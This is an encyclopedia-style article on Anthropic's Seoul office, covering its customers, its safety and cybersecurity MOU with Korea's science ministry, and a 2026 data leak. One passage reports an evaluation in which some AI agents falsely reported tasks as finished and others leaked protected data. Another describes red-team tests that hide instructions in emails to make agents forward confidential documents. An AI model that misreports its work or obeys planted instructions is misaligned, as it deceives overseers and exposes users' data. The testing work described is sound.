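# Anthropic's office in South Korea

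## What was announced and when the office opened

Anthropic, a US artificial intelligence (AI) company, announced on 23 October 2025 that it would open an office in Seoul, South Korea, in "early 2026". The office opened on 17 June 2026. It sells Anthropic's AI models to Korean businesses, looks for partners and deals with the Korean government. Five days before the opening, a US government order led Anthropic to take its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline for all customers, including those in South Korea.

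Former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. Its main product is Claude, a family of AI models with a chat service and other products that run on them. With one of these products, Claude Code, a programmer describes a task and Claude writes, edits and runs the software. Claude's models are foundation models, which are large and general enough for other companies to build many different products on them. The Korean legal technology firm Law&Company, for example, runs its assistant for lawyers on Claude. The Korean government also backs domestic foundation models for fields such as defence and health care, where it puts more weight on data security and national control, according to Republic World's *South Korea Looks Beyond OpenAI, Begins Talks With Anthropic* (2026).

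Anthropic dealt mainly with two public bodies in Korea. The Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communication technology) leads the government's AI policy and is headed by Bae Kyung-hoon, who is also a deputy prime minister. The National AI Strategy Committee answers to the president and coordinates AI plans across the government. Lim Munyoung was its standing vice chairman when Anthropic announced the office. The government wants Korea to become one of the world's three leading AI powers by 2030, and Anthropic's managers have repeatedly cited this goal when explaining why the company came to Korea.

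### A registered company before an office

Anthropic had been preparing for the Korean market for months before it announced anything about an office. It held its first event in the country, the *Seoul Builder Summit* for startups, with the Korean firm Coxwave in March 2025. Kate Jensen, chief revenue officer according to The Asia Business Daily's *'OpenAI Rival' Anthropic Enters Korea... Establishes Anthropic Korea*, said at the summit that Anthropic would make its first full-scale investment in the Asia-Pacific region in 2025 and that it planned a branch in Korea.

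On 28 July 2025 Anthropic finished registering a Korean subsidiary, Anthropic Korea Limited Company. Its registered purposes, as The Asia Business Daily lists them, are those of a sales and service company. They include selling and licensing AI software and services, helping and advising customers who use AI, managing intellectual property, and running a telecommunications sales business. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, had set up its own Korean corporation about two months earlier, in May 2025, and had begun to recruit staff for it.

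Press accounts of Anthropic's "entry" into Korea can refer to the subsidiary's registration in July 2025, the announcement in October 2025 or the office's opening in June 2026, and some confuse these events. The subsidiary had been registered for almost eleven months when the office opened.

### The announcement of 23 October 2025

Anthropic (2025) announced Seoul as its third office in Asia-Pacific, after Tokyo and Bengaluru. Bengaluru was not yet open, so the count followed the order in which the company had planned the offices. When the Tokyo office opened, Anthropic described it as its first in the region, and chief executive Dario Amodei travelled to Japan for the occasion and met Prime Minister Takaichi. The Bengaluru office opened in February 2026, a few days before the report in Business Today's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

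Anthropic justified the expansion mainly by its growth in Asia-Pacific, where it said its run-rate revenue had risen more than tenfold within a year. Run-rate revenue is the revenue of a recent period scaled up to a full year, so a firm that takes in $1 million in one month has a run rate of $12 million. For a fast-growing company, this figure is well above what it actually earned over the past twelve months, and it holds only if customers keep spending at the same pace. Anthropic also reported eight times as many large business accounts in the region as a year earlier, counting customers worth more than $100,000 each in run-rate revenue. It did not disclose the revenue or the number of accounts behind these increases, or give separate figures for Korea.

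Anthropic pointed to heavy use of Claude in Korea, which by its own count ranked in the global top five, and to existing customers such as SK Telecom, the country's largest telecommunications company. Amodei spoke of local partnerships that would show what advanced AI could do in combination with Korean technology and institutions. Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, said a local team would let the company work more closely with large firms and startups and give them the support they needed.

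Anthropic also promised the government that its work in Korea would be "closely aligned" with the national AI strategy. It said that company leaders would visit Seoul the following week to meet customers and partners. The company said it was building a "comprehensive local team" and referred applicants to its careers page, but it did not name the office's head or give an address, the number of staff or an opening date more exact than "early 2026".

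### Mann's meetings in Seoul, November 2025

Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's co-founders, was in Seoul two weeks after the announcement and met Lim at the National AI Strategy Committee on 5 November 2025. The committee made the meeting public the same day. According to The Asia Business Daily's *National AI Strategy Committee’s Vice Chairman Lim Munyoung Meets Anthropic Co-founder*, the committee explained its Korea AI Action Plan and its progress in carrying it out. The two sides then discussed Anthropic's approach to safety, including "responsible scaling" (its term for tightening safeguards as its models become more capable), its plans for the Korean market and possible areas of cooperation.

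Mann called Korea a key market, repeated the top-five ranking, and confirmed that an office would open there in early 2026, after those in Japan and India. He said Anthropic hoped to contribute to the responsible spread of AI and to make Korean startups and companies more competitive abroad. Lim's reply was mostly about safety. He said the country also had to manage the risks of more advanced models, and praised Anthropic's work on making its models safe. He hoped the Korean office would lead to lasting cooperation between the two sides.

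Neither of them announced an agreement, but Anthropic publicly repeated the early 2026 date, this time to a government body. Lim responded by welcoming the company as a partner on safety, an early sign of what Korean officials wanted from it. Anthropic's own announcement had focused on customers and growth.

The next day Mann spoke to more than 150 developers, founders and executives at an evening event in the Itaewon district, which Anthropic held with the investment firms Altos Ventures and Saehan Venture Capital. He talked about Claude Code and the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside data and tools. Jo Zhu Kennedy, who ran Anthropic's startup partnerships, confirmed the plans for Seoul. The Seoul office opened seven months later, after the one in Tokyo, but KoreaTechDesk, a startup news site, mistakenly reported the event as the opening of Anthropic's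 first office in Asia-Pacific.

### Amodei's talk with the science minister, February 2026

The next high-level contact was at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Bae led the Korean delegation and met separately with Amodei, as The Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyunghun Holds Bilateral Meeting with Anthropic CEO* reported.

Accounts of what Bae and Amodei discussed differ. Digital Today, a Korean technology news outlet, mentions cooperation on AI safety and the outlook for industry. IANS's *Science minister shares S. Korea's AI vision at India Impact Summit*, which relies on the Korean news agency Yonhap, refers more generally to cooperation in the AI industry. Only Fintech News Hong Kong, citing The Chosun Daily, reports that they talked about the planned Seoul office. This is plausible, since Anthropic had just opened its Bengaluru office and planned to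 open in Seoul next, but the claim comes second-hand from unnamed government and industry sources.

In March, a ministry official confirmed the February meeting to the Korea Herald but said that "nothing has been decided" on a memorandum of understanding (MOU) or any other form of cooperation, according to The Tribune's *South Korea in early talks with Anthropic on AI cooperation*. An MOU is a signed statement of intended cooperation and is normally not legally binding. On 11 May the ministry held a round table with Anthropic on AI and cybersecurity, which The Asia Business Daily's *MSIT and Anthropic Discuss 'Mythos' Issues* describes as a follow-up to New Delhi. Second Vice Minister Ryu Jemyung represented the ministry, and Michael Sellitto, who has a global policy role at Anthropic, represented the company. The two sides signed an MOU in the week the office opened.

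Amodei also attended a summit that South Korean President Lee Jae Myung hosted in San Francisco, according to Chanlett-Avery and Lee, writing for the Asia Society. Other AI executives were there, as were the heads of Samsung Electronics, SK Group, Hyundai Motor Group and Naver.

### Choi's appointment and the delay

Anthropic began hiring in Seoul in February 2026. In mid-March, Republic World reported that the company was preparing an office focused on sales to businesses, "pending the appointment of a country manager".

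On 26 May Anthropic named KiYoung Choi representative director of Korea, the title Korean companies give to the executive who legally represents them. Choi came from the data company Snowflake, where he had been general manager for Korea, and had earlier run the Korean business or held similar country roles at Google Cloud, Adobe, Autodesk and Microsoft. In more than thirty years he had mostly sold foreign software to large Korean companies and helped them adopt it. Anthropic made him responsible for its "go-to-market strategy" in Korea, meaning its plan for whom to sell to and how. Choi said that he had joined because Korean organisations combined technical depth with a commitment to responsible use, and that Anthropic meant to stay for the long term.

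Chris Ciauri, Anthropic's managing director for business outside the United States, said that Choi would build the team and local partnerships. Ciauri has a similar background. Anthropic said when it hired him that he had led Google Cloud's business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and then the software company Unily.

The opening slipped from "early 2026" to the middle of June. In its statements of May and June, Anthropic gave no reason for the delay and did not mention the earlier date. The most likely explanation is that it had not yet appointed a country manager. Hiring had started in February, the opening depended on the appointment according to the March report, and the office opened three weeks after Choi's name became public. This is an inference, and the company may have had other reasons, such as the search for premises or the order in which it opened its other offices. The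 US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cannot have caused the delay, because it came on 12 June, after Anthropic had said that its leaders would travel to Seoul within weeks to open the office.

### The opening on 17 June 2026

Tom Brown, a co-founder in charge of the company's computing capacity, had planned to attend, but because of the order Anthropic sent him and other senior technical staff to Washington instead. 이 (2026) reported this in *앤트로픽, 한국 법인 본격 가동*, written for the technology news site ZDNet Korea from the press conference at the Conrad hotel in Seoul. Ciauri and Choi presented the office without him.

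Ciauri called Korea one of the fastest-growing markets in the world and promised a dedicated team in Seoul for commercial, technical, policy and operational work, which he intended to expand quickly. He said the company's revenue had grown from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion a few weeks before the opening, and that he expected a similar path in Korea, according to Nam (2026) in *Anthropic opens Seoul office to expand ties with Korean AI ecosystem*. Nam calls these figures revenue, but a rise that large within about half a year only makes sense as a run rate, not as money that Anthropic had already collected.

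Choi tied the opening to the government's themes, saying that Korean companies and institutions saw innovation and safety as goals that belong together and that the office gave Anthropic a long-term base for working with them. He also told reporters that Korea's general law on AI, its ambition to become a top-three AI power and its strength in memory chips were reasons for setting up there.

The press conference was one of several events that week. On the Tuesday, Anthropic and the investment firm BASS Ventures had brought together more than 100 founders and developers for an afternoon of building software with Claude. Alongside the press conference, Anthropic met privately with managers of large Korean firms to explain its business plans. In its statement on the opening, the company listed new or larger contracts with Korean companies, free access to Claude for up to 60 university researchers,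 and the MOU with the science ministry. It gave more details about the MOU a day later.

### What the office does

When Anthropic appointed Choi, it said the Korean team would form partnerships with large companies and startups, liaise with government and research institutions, and support developers who build with Claude. Ciauri's breakdown of the staff into commercial, technical, policy and operations roles fits this description. In these statements, neither Anthropic nor Ciauri mentioned developing or training models in Seoul. The researchers Anthropic supports in Korea work at universities, and its role is to give them access to Claude.

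Other firms handle much of Anthropic's selling in South Korea. Late in 2025, before it had an office there, Anthropic reportedly chose six Korean resellers, including LG CNS and Samsung SDS, the IT services companies of the LG and Samsung groups. Both are also large customers. Choi has said that Anthropic will not give any partner exclusive rights and will choose among them according to each customer's needs. Korean companies could therefore buy Claude despite the office's delay, but they had no local manager with the authority to negotiate and no staff nearby to help with problems.

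At the opening, Choi told journalists that Anthropic was considering ways to keep customers' data in South Korea and use local infrastructure, because Korean companies have strict requirements and work under particular regulations. Choi gave no date for the plan.

The size of the office is not public. In June, Anthropic said only that it was hiring for "a range of roles". Its opening statement did not include an address, and the Conrad was the venue for the press conference, not the office. Legally, the business belongs to the July 2025 subsidiary.

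### The other Asia-Pacific offices, and Seoul since June

Seoul was third in Anthropic's announcement but probably fourth to open. In the week of the opening, Digital Today's *Science ministry, Anthropic sign MOU on global AI safety and security* called it the fourth, and OraCore's *South Korea and Anthropic deepen AI safety ties* names the three earlier locations as Japan, India and Australia. If that is right, the Sydney office opened during the months when Seoul's was delayed. Later lists cannot confirm this because they do not follow the order of opening. For instance, Ang (2026), in *Anthropic will open its Singapore office in October*, puts Seoul ahead of Bengaluru, which had opened four months earlier.

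The fifth office is Singapore, the company's first in Southeast Asia. Anthropic announced it on 16 September 2026 and this time scheduled the opening for October. It had already appointed the head of the office, Dale Finlay, who came from OpenAI after six months in charge of its regional sales strategy. Anthropic was then recruiting for nine positions there, in sales, marketing and applied AI, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic to set up fifth APAC office in Singapore* (2026). Anthropic gave the same reasons as for Seoul: strong demand from businesses, high use of Claude relative to population, and a government interested in both innovation and safety.

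The latest news of the Seoul office itself, from late August 2026, is about sales hiring. *앤트로픽, 韓 B2B 공략 속도…리셀러·SI 채널 키운다* (이, 2026) reported that Anthropic was looking for a manager for its resellers and systems integrators, which build and run IT systems for other companies. The manager would negotiate contracts with these partners, train them, meet quarterly revenue targets and settle conflicts when a partner and Anthropic's own sales staff pursue the same customer. Anthropic was also hiring a sales director for large businesses and an account executive for retail and consumer goods companies.

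Anthropic wrote in the advertisement that many of the processes needed to run a partner business in Korea did not exist yet, and that building them would take up much of the first year. It also expected the methods it developed with its first Korean partners to influence how it runs such programmes in other countries.

Choi was more definite about keeping data in the country at a forum for financial companies on 27 August, where he said that Anthropic planned to offer two recent models, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, from Amazon Web Services' cloud data centres in Korea. Until then, the only Claude model available there had been the much older Sonnet 3.5. Once the new models are available there, Korean customers can use them without sending data abroad, which matters most to banks and other regulated companies.

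## Anthropic's case for Korea: companies and developers as customers

ChatGPT grew mainly among consumers, while Anthropic has concentrated on programmers and business customers, as 유 (2026) noted in *'오픈AI 대항마' 앤트로픽이 한국을 전진기지로 선택한 이유*. Anthropic's executives therefore make their case for Korea by describing a country with very active programmers and large firms that buy software for tens of thousands of employees at a time.

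When Anthropic announced the office, chief commercial officer Paul Smith told Reuters (2025) that a quarter of all Claude Code use was in Asia and that the tool's most active user was in South Korea. The company also said that weekly Claude Code users in Korea had grown sixfold in four months. It gave no starting number, but the growth probably began from a low base, since Claude Code had only become generally available that May.

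By the time the office opened in June 2026, Anthropic's argument had broadened. Besides the country's AI law, Choi pointed to its "full-stack" AI capabilities, according to 정 (2026), in *앤트로픽, 서울 사무소 공식 출범…네이버·넥슨·LG CNS 등과 전방위 협력*. A stack is the set of layers an AI product depends on, from memory chips and data centres to the software people use. According to 유 (2026), in *앤트로픽, 한국 사업 본격화···"AI 생태계 전반 협력"*, Anthropic cited the law, the developers, the chip industry and the service companies. The chip industry matters more for Anthropic's supplies than for its sales, but the other items all affect who might buy Claude.

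Ciauri also made Korea's general AI law, the AI Framework Act, part of the sales case. Nam reported that he saw a "shared philosophy" between Anthropic and the act. Yoo (2026) reports in *Anthropic Lands in South Korea Amid Fallout from Mythos Export Controls* that he praised it for promoting innovation while regulating according to risk. A law that makes companies manage the risks of AI could favour a supplier that advertises its safety work, though neither executive said so directly.

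The structure of Korean business groups may be the best commercial argument for Korea, though the executives did not dwell on it. LG CNS and Samsung SDS run systems for the rest of their groups and for outside clients. If either company adopts Claude, it can introduce Claude to its sister companies and then sell that experience to outside clients. Anthropic can therefore reach many employees through very few negotiations.

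### Naver, Nexon and other software teams

Anthropic published most of its list of Korean customers on the day the office opened. The most prominent is Naver, the country's largest web portal, which has given Claude Code to its entire engineering organisation even though it builds its own AI models. Anthropic says thousands of engineers there use it. Nam called the rollout the largest corporate deployment in Asia. According to Shin's article *Anthropic*, which covered the press conference for the newspaper Edaily, the company described it only as one of the largest.

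Naver had also bought a competing coding tool, Cursor, from the US company Anysphere a year earlier. From June 2025 it told 4,500 employees to actively use Cursor, and it expected more than 2,000 to do so, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Adopts Company-wide AI Coding Tool "Cursor"... Cursor CEO Meets Lee Haejin*. Anthropic says Naver's engineers use Claude Code to "diversify their coding tools". Naver has therefore probably added Claude Code without replacing Cursor, and engineers who have both can shift to whichever they prefer.

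Nexon, an online game company, uses Claude Code to write, review and release code for live-service games, which it keeps updating while millions of people play them. Anthropic does not say how many Nexon engineers use the tool.

Encar, a used-car platform, gives all its development staff Claude Code accounts worth $100 a month each, according to Herald Business' *Claude Code support extended to all developers*. It is also extending AI use to its product managers and testers.

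### LG, Samsung and other large companies

LG CNS is introducing Claude in stages to thousands of employees, who use it to develop software and build systems for clients. It also plans to deploy Claude across the LG Group. Choi said at the press conference that Anthropic had put LG CNS forward because it moved quickly and showed results, but Shin's report does not include those results.

Samsung SDS started with its own staff, under a policy it calls "Client Zero" of testing new technology internally before selling it to customers. By the time of the opening, it was supplying Samsung Electronics employees with Claude Code and Claude Cowork, a tool that carries out office tasks. On 24 July 2026 it signed a strategic partnership with Anthropic in San Francisco. 연 (2026), in *삼성SDS, 앤스로픽과 전략적 파트너십 '클로드 기반 AI 사업 확대'*, reported that about 70,000 employees at 20 Samsung companies had access to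 Claude Enterprise, the version for large organisations. This is the largest Korean deployment with a published headcount.

SK Telecom was already using Claude and had built its own customer service model with it. Anthropic says the model has improved service and supported customer service staff. SK Telecom and Samsung both own shares in Anthropic, so their purchases are weaker evidence of demand than those of companies without a stake.

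The shopping broadcaster CJ OnStyle adopted Claude Enterprise as its official company-wide AI platform in June 2026. Its buyers, programme makers and technical staff all use it. The children's charity Good Neighbors Korea is introducing Claude to analyse the results of its programmes and to look up welfare law and internal guidelines.

### How Hanwha keeps its data in the region

Hanwha Solutions, the energy, chemicals and materials arm of the Hanwha group, offers Claude to employees around the world through Amazon Bedrock, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that gives companies access to AI models from several makers. Amazon runs the models in its own data centres, and each customer chooses a region, a group of data centres in one area, to handle its requests. If a Hanwha employee asks Claude to summarise a contract, the model processes the text in a data centre in the chosen region. The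 company can show an auditor where its data was, and it deals with Amazon, which may already supply its other computing.

Anthropic says this arrangement meets strict requirements for keeping data in the region, but does not name the region or explain where the requirements come from. The region may not be Korea, because Amazon's data centres there still offered only the old Sonnet 3.5 in August. Until then, Hanwha's staff must have used either that model in Korea or newer ones in data centres abroad.

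### Why these sales need people in Seoul

A programmer can subscribe to Claude Code with a credit card, but a group of 20 companies buying for 70,000 people will negotiate price and liability, ask who may see its data, and want someone to call when the system fails. It also has to connect Claude to its existing software and teach employees to use it. Anthropic can do some of this work from Seoul and pass the rest to partners that already know the customer.

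Samsung SDS is the clearest example of such a partner. In September 2026 it became the first Korean company to reach the "Select" tier of Anthropic's partner network, according to *Samsung SDS joins Anthropic's Claude Partner Network as Select-tier partner* (Lee, 2026). Anthropic gives this status to firms with certified technical skills and experience running Claude in customers' day-to-day systems. Samsung SDS advises companies on adopting Claude, supplies it through Bedrock, builds and operates the resulting services and provides technical support. It is also training "applied AI engineers" to support customers throughout this process. The two companies plan joint marketing and trial projects, and Samsung SDS is looking for customers in the public sector, finance, manufacturing and logistics.

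Anthropic reportedly chose six resellers in Korea in late 2025, but when reporters asked in June 2026, Ciauri said there was nothing to announce and that a reseller model "may be possible in the future". The accounts may differ because the six firms were selling access through Amazon, while Ciauri was talking about subscriptions that come directly from Anthropic. Samsung SDS's certification covers reselling Claude through Amazon Bedrock.

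Choi also named Google Cloud, and later Microsoft, as cloud companies through which Anthropic wants to expand in Korea. He promised to improve performance in Korean and to work on customers' compliance with local rules. These rules matter even when a company is satisfied with the model, because its legal department can block a purchase that its engineers want.

### Startups and developers

Startups spend little at first, but they can build Claude into products that many other businesses use. Channel Corp has done this with Channel Talk, a customer service platform on which Claude answers enquiries and analyses service and sales data. More than 230,000 companies in Korea, Japan and the United States use Channel Talk, but Anthropic does not say how many of them use the features that run on Claude.

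Law&Company's assistant for lawyers works on the same principle. Anthropic says that Law&Company and WRTN, a Korean AI service company, have both been customers for several years, but it does not describe how WRTN uses Claude.

Anthropic runs its Claude for Startups support programme in Korea and has supported developer meetups there since September 2025. Each meetup has drawn more than 100 people, 이 reported. Anthropic also planned a hackathon for the day after the office opened, with the US coding platform Replit and two Korean investment firms, Korea Investment Partners and Korea Investment Accelerator. Teams were to build services using Claude Code, with advice from Anthropic and Replit engineers.

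Such events are a cheap way for Anthropic to find future customers. A founder who learns to build on Claude has some reason to stay with it as the business grows, because changing models would mean testing the product again. Attendance is poor evidence of sales, though, because developers go to the events of several AI companies and much of their software can switch between models.

### OpenAI and Google in the same companies

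OpenAI's Korean corporation was already about a year old when Anthropic appointed Choi. *Anthropic*, The Asia Business Daily's report on the opening, calls the company a latecomer to the market. Asked how Anthropic would differ from OpenAI, its executives said it had focused on safety and business customers since its founding. Ciauri said Anthropic had the largest share of the enterprise market, 40% "as of four months ago", but Yoo does not report how Ciauri measured that share or whether it included Korea.

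Google competes with Claude through its Gemini models but also helps sell it, since Google Cloud is one of the channels Anthropic wants to use in Korea.

Korean companies can use more than one AI supplier. Samsung SDS works with OpenAI and Google Cloud as well as Anthropic, and makes ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude available to all Samsung companies, so the 70,000 people with access to Claude can also use its main rivals. This arrangement makes it easy for Anthropic to start selling to a large corporate group, but the group can also reduce its spending on Claude without much disruption.

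OpenAI also has Korean customers that rely on its coding tool. Musinsa, one of the country's largest online fashion platforms, says AI coding tools raised its developers' productivity by about 75%. Tech Times' *Musinsa Says AI Coding Tools Lifted Developer Productivity 75%* (2026) attributes the gain to OpenAI's Codex and notes that Musinsa devised the measure itself and has not explained it in detail. This is weak evidence, but Anthropic's list of Korean customers includes no productivity figures.

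Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun to compete on data protection also. On 2 September 2026 Anthropic introduced a security feature called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *'모델' 다음은 '데이터 통제권'···오픈AI·앤트로픽, 기업용 AI 보안 승부* (유, 2026) describes it as part of a move by both companies to give business customers more control over their data, because businesses worry that trade secrets will leak when employees use AI.

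### What customers have reported since June

Most of what is known about these deployments comes from Anthropic or from partners that sell Claude. A rollout also shows who has access to Claude but gives little evidence of how much they use it. A deployment "across the entire engineering organisation" could mean that everyone works with Claude Code all day or that most people have tried it once.

Samsung SDS has published the most about actual use. 연 reported that in the first few weeks its employees exchanged more than a million messages with Claude, and nearly half of the users worked with Claude Code. But the company did not say how many people sent those messages or what they achieved with them, and early use includes a lot of experimentation. The figure of 70,000 employees with access was the same in July, September and November, so either the deployment had stopped growing or the company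 and the press kept repeating an old number.

Samsung SDS is also the best evidence of a satisfied customer. Within three months of the office's opening, it went from rolling out Claude inside the group to becoming a formal partner, though it now has a commercial interest in praising the product. It is too early to judge the mid-2026 deployments by renewals. Neither side has disclosed how long the contracts run, but if they last a year, the first will come up for renewal in the summer of 2027.

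On 8 October 2026 the US security startup Cathedral, a participant in Anthropic's programme for outside security researchers, got into Anthropic's internal systems without permission. Anthropic noticed two days later and cut off access the same day. The breach affected about 100 Korean business accounts, according to 서 and 최 (2026), in *[단독] 앤트로픽서 국내 기업 계정 100여 건 유출..."개보위에 정보 유출 신고"*, written for the news site iNews24. The exposed data included names, email addresses, subscription levels and measures of use and spending. The reported list does not include conversations with Claude. Anthropic said that Cathedral had broken the programme's rules and had confirmed in writing that it had deleted the data.

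Anthropic may lose more goodwill over its delay in disclosing the leak than over the break-in. It reported the leak to Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission 21 days after discovering the intrusion and informed customers after 28 days. Korean law generally allows 72 hours for each, as 서 and 최 (2026) explained in *[단독] 앤트로픽, 정보 유출 인지 21일 뒤 신고…'72시간 의무' 위반 논란*. The 72 hours start when a company learns that personal data has leaked, which may have been later than the day Anthropic noticed the intrusion. The commission opened a formal investigation on 10 November.

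The possible fines are small, at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000) per violation. In 2023 the commission fined OpenAI 3.6 million won for reporting a ChatGPT leak late. The embarrassment of a fine would matter more to Anthropic than the money, because the company markets itself on safety and has just opened an office partly to deal with Korean requirements.

Four customers reacted cautiously, but none spoke of cancelling. 최 reported in a follow-up article that CJ OnStyle said it was not among the companies affected, while Samsung SDS and LG CNS said they could not confirm whether they were. Another IT services company that uses Claude Enterprise was waiting for further findings from Anthropic.

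The leak also gave an indication of how many Korean customers Anthropic has, a number it does not publish. If 최 is right to treat the 100 or so accounts as separate companies, at least 100 Korean firms had Claude Enterprise, far more than the handful that have said so publicly. Worldwide, Anthropic reported more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to the end of September, but that count covers all its products and is not broken down by country.

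### Ciauri's growth forecast

At the opening, Ciauri forecast that the Korean business would follow a path similar to the whole company's. Anthropic's annual recurring revenue, as Yoo calls it, had grown more than fivefold in about five months, to $47 billion.

The forecast is difficult to check because Anthropic has not published its revenue in Korea, and Ciauri did not say how long the same growth would take there. If the business was small in June, a few large contracts could multiply it by five. If Samsung paid Encar's price of $100 a month for each of its 70,000 employees with access, it would spend $84 million a year, less than 0.2% of $47 billion. Samsung could pay less because of volume discounts, or more if its programmers use Claude heavily.

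Korea could therefore grow as fast as Ciauri expects and still contribute little to Anthropic's total revenue. The sixfold rise in weekly Claude Code users in 2025 makes rapid growth plausible, but the product was new. Revenue also depends on how much each user pays and how much of their work companies like Samsung and Naver do with competing tools.

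## The Korean government's case: a foreign partner under Korean rules

The government's AI action plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), covers 2026 to 2028. Its main goal is to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. The National AI Strategy Committee set the plan's direction when it began work on 8 September 2025. It held about a hundred meetings over the next three months and finished a draft in November, the month of Ben Mann's visit, and the final version followed in February 2026. The government wants to build up the AI industry, bring AI into the whole economy and state, and contribute to an "AI basic society", its term for a society in which everyone benefits from AI. The plan divides this work into twelve fields, including computing infrastructure, skilled staff, AI models, regulatory reform, public services and defence.

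A foreign company can help with only some of these. The Seoul office adds nothing to the state's programme for home-built models, but Anthropic can help companies and public bodies use AI, and it knows how to test powerful models for dangerous behaviour.

Korean officials talk mostly about safety testing. Lim told Mann in 2025 that an AI basic society needed a safe AI ecosystem. Lee Do-gyu, who is in charge of information and communications policy at the science ministry, also gave a reason to hurry. Digital Today quotes him as calling the next two to three years a "golden time" that will decide who dominates the global AI market. *정부, 앤트로픽과 'AI 안전' 협력 체결* (김미정, 2026) reports that the government intends to use its work with leading foreign companies to improve Korea's own safety testing system and to take part in international discussions.

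김동원 (2026) reported in *AI 안전도 '그들만의 리그'* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which build the strongest AI models, are planning a joint body to set standards for testing such models and responding to accidents. The body, provisionally called SAFA, is planned for late 2026 or early 2027. Kim Myung-joo, the director of the Korea AI Safety Institute, said that Korea had to acquire advanced AI technology and testing skills quickly if it wanted a say in these matters. He wants Korea to help decide on restrictions rather than have them imposed on it.

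### The talks of 11 May 2026

Vice Minister Ryu's meeting with Michael Sellitto was mainly about Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding software flaws that the ministry feared it could undermine existing security systems. The foreign ministry, the National Intelligence Service, the Financial Services Commission and the Financial Security Institute also took part, according to Digital Today's *Govt asks Anthropic to share info ahead of vulnerability disclosure*. Kim Myung-joo attended for the AI Safety Institute and Oh Jinyoung for the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), which deals with hacking attacks on companies. Bae had met Korean AI companies about the same problem three days before the meeting with Sellitto.

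The ministry proposed that Anthropic work with Korean security companies and institutions, and asked the company for information that would let Korea prepare before flaws became public. Publishing a flaw also informs attackers, so a bank that hears about it a week early has time to repair its systems first. The Asia Business Daily reported that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive use of Mythos, had found more than 16,000 flaws in participants' software and in freely available code by the time of its first report in May.

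The ministry also presented Korea's AI law as a model attracting attention abroad and asked Anthropic to share its experience. MLex's *Anthropic, South Korea explore cooperation on AI safety, cyber risks* (2026), a summary of the ministry's statement, records an agreement to continue working-level talks but no promise by Anthropic of early warnings. On 29 May the government adopted its own plan against AI-enabled attacks, starting with a joint response by the state and companies when flaws become public. KISA obtained access to Mythos a few days later.

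### What the MOU covers

Lee Do-gyu and Chris Ciauri signed the memorandum of understanding on 18 June 2026, the day after the office opened, according to *과기정통부-앤트로픽, AI 안전·사이버 보안 업무협약 체결* (박, 2026). Anthropic and the ministry emphasise different points in their summaries of it.

Anthropic's summary of the MOU begins with the public sector, where it says the agreement will support "safe and responsible adoption of AI". Press reports of the ministry's account omit this and cover only safety and cybersecurity. Republic World had already reported in March that Bae and Amodei discussed using AI in public services, though the ministry did not confirm it. This clause could bring Anthropic more business than any other, but it is also the vaguest. Anthropic's summary names no agency that would use Claude, no budget and no product.

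The clause on safety tests is more specific. Anthropic and the Korea AI Safety Institute are to examine how safe Anthropic's models are in Korea and how easily people could misuse them. The ministry also mentions red-team evaluations of autonomous agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps, for instance by opening files and sending emails. In these evaluations, testers act as attackers. For example, they might hide an instruction in an email to see whether the agent obeys it and forwards confidential documents.

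Under the third clause, the two sides will exchange information on cyber threats that involve AI. The ministry's summary includes a study of how AI changes attack and defence, and a joint search for weak points in finance and other industries. This partly meets Ryu's request from May, but neither summary includes a deadline for warnings or an obligation to tell Korea about a flaw before telling the public.

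### Why a model needs separate tests in Korean

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests partly by showing them examples, and most of the available material is in English. Much of this training carries over to other languages, but not all of it. A model that refuses to write a fraud script in English may write one when asked in Korean slang. It can also refuse a harmless question because it misinterprets a Korean expression.

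Some dangers are specific to Korea, so an English test translated into Korean would miss them. In a familiar type of Korean phone fraud, the caller poses as a public prosecutor and tells the victim to move money to a "safe" account. A tester who knows this fraud can ask Claude to write the caller's lines and judge whether they would fool anyone in Korea.

Korean companies have begun to build tests for such differences. The telecom operator KT worked with 17 experts from companies, public bodies and universities on XL-SafetyBench, a set of 5,500 test items for ten countries including Korea, Japan and Germany. It tests both a model's safety and whether the model recognises each country's social norms and sensitive subjects, according to *KT, AI 안전성·문화적 민감성 평가 벤치마크 'XL-SafetyBench' 공개* (서, 2026).

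Claude's skill in Korean does not guarantee that it is safe in Korean. In October 2026 researchers at Seoul National University published the results of a Korean-language test with 9,396 questions in seven areas, none of them about safety. Claude Opus 4.7 came first in four areas. 서 (2026) reported in *'국산 vs 외산' 서울대 AI 한국어 능력 평가 결과 'GPT·클로드 판정승'* that it answered 98.76% of the questions on literary context correctly. If Claude's safeguards failed in Korean and it wrote a fraud script, its fluency would make the script more convincing.

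### What the AI Safety Institute has published

The Korea AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 as part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state research body under the science ministry. It tested 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026, but the list it released in May 2026 gave little more than the models' names and what the tests covered. Only one Korean model, Kakao's Kanana, had received a more open evaluation, according to *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, 2026). People in the industry suspected that the institute did not want to expose the gap between Korean models and the best foreign ones.

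The institute published its first detailed report on 15 June 2026, three days before the ministry signed the MOU. The institute and its counterpart in Singapore had tested whether AI agents leak sensitive data while doing ordinary office tasks. Some agents did the task well but still passed on information they should have protected. Others reported a task as finished without using the tools it required. The report calls the models A, B and C, so readers cannot tell whether Claude was among them.

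Kim has promised to publish as much as possible from now on, unless the company refuses, and to withhold a model's name if the company asks. Anthropic could therefore keep an unfavourable result private.

Neither Anthropic nor the institute appears to have published a joint test or result since June. In October, the institute was still testing recent Korean and foreign models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, national security and autonomous action, according to 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*.

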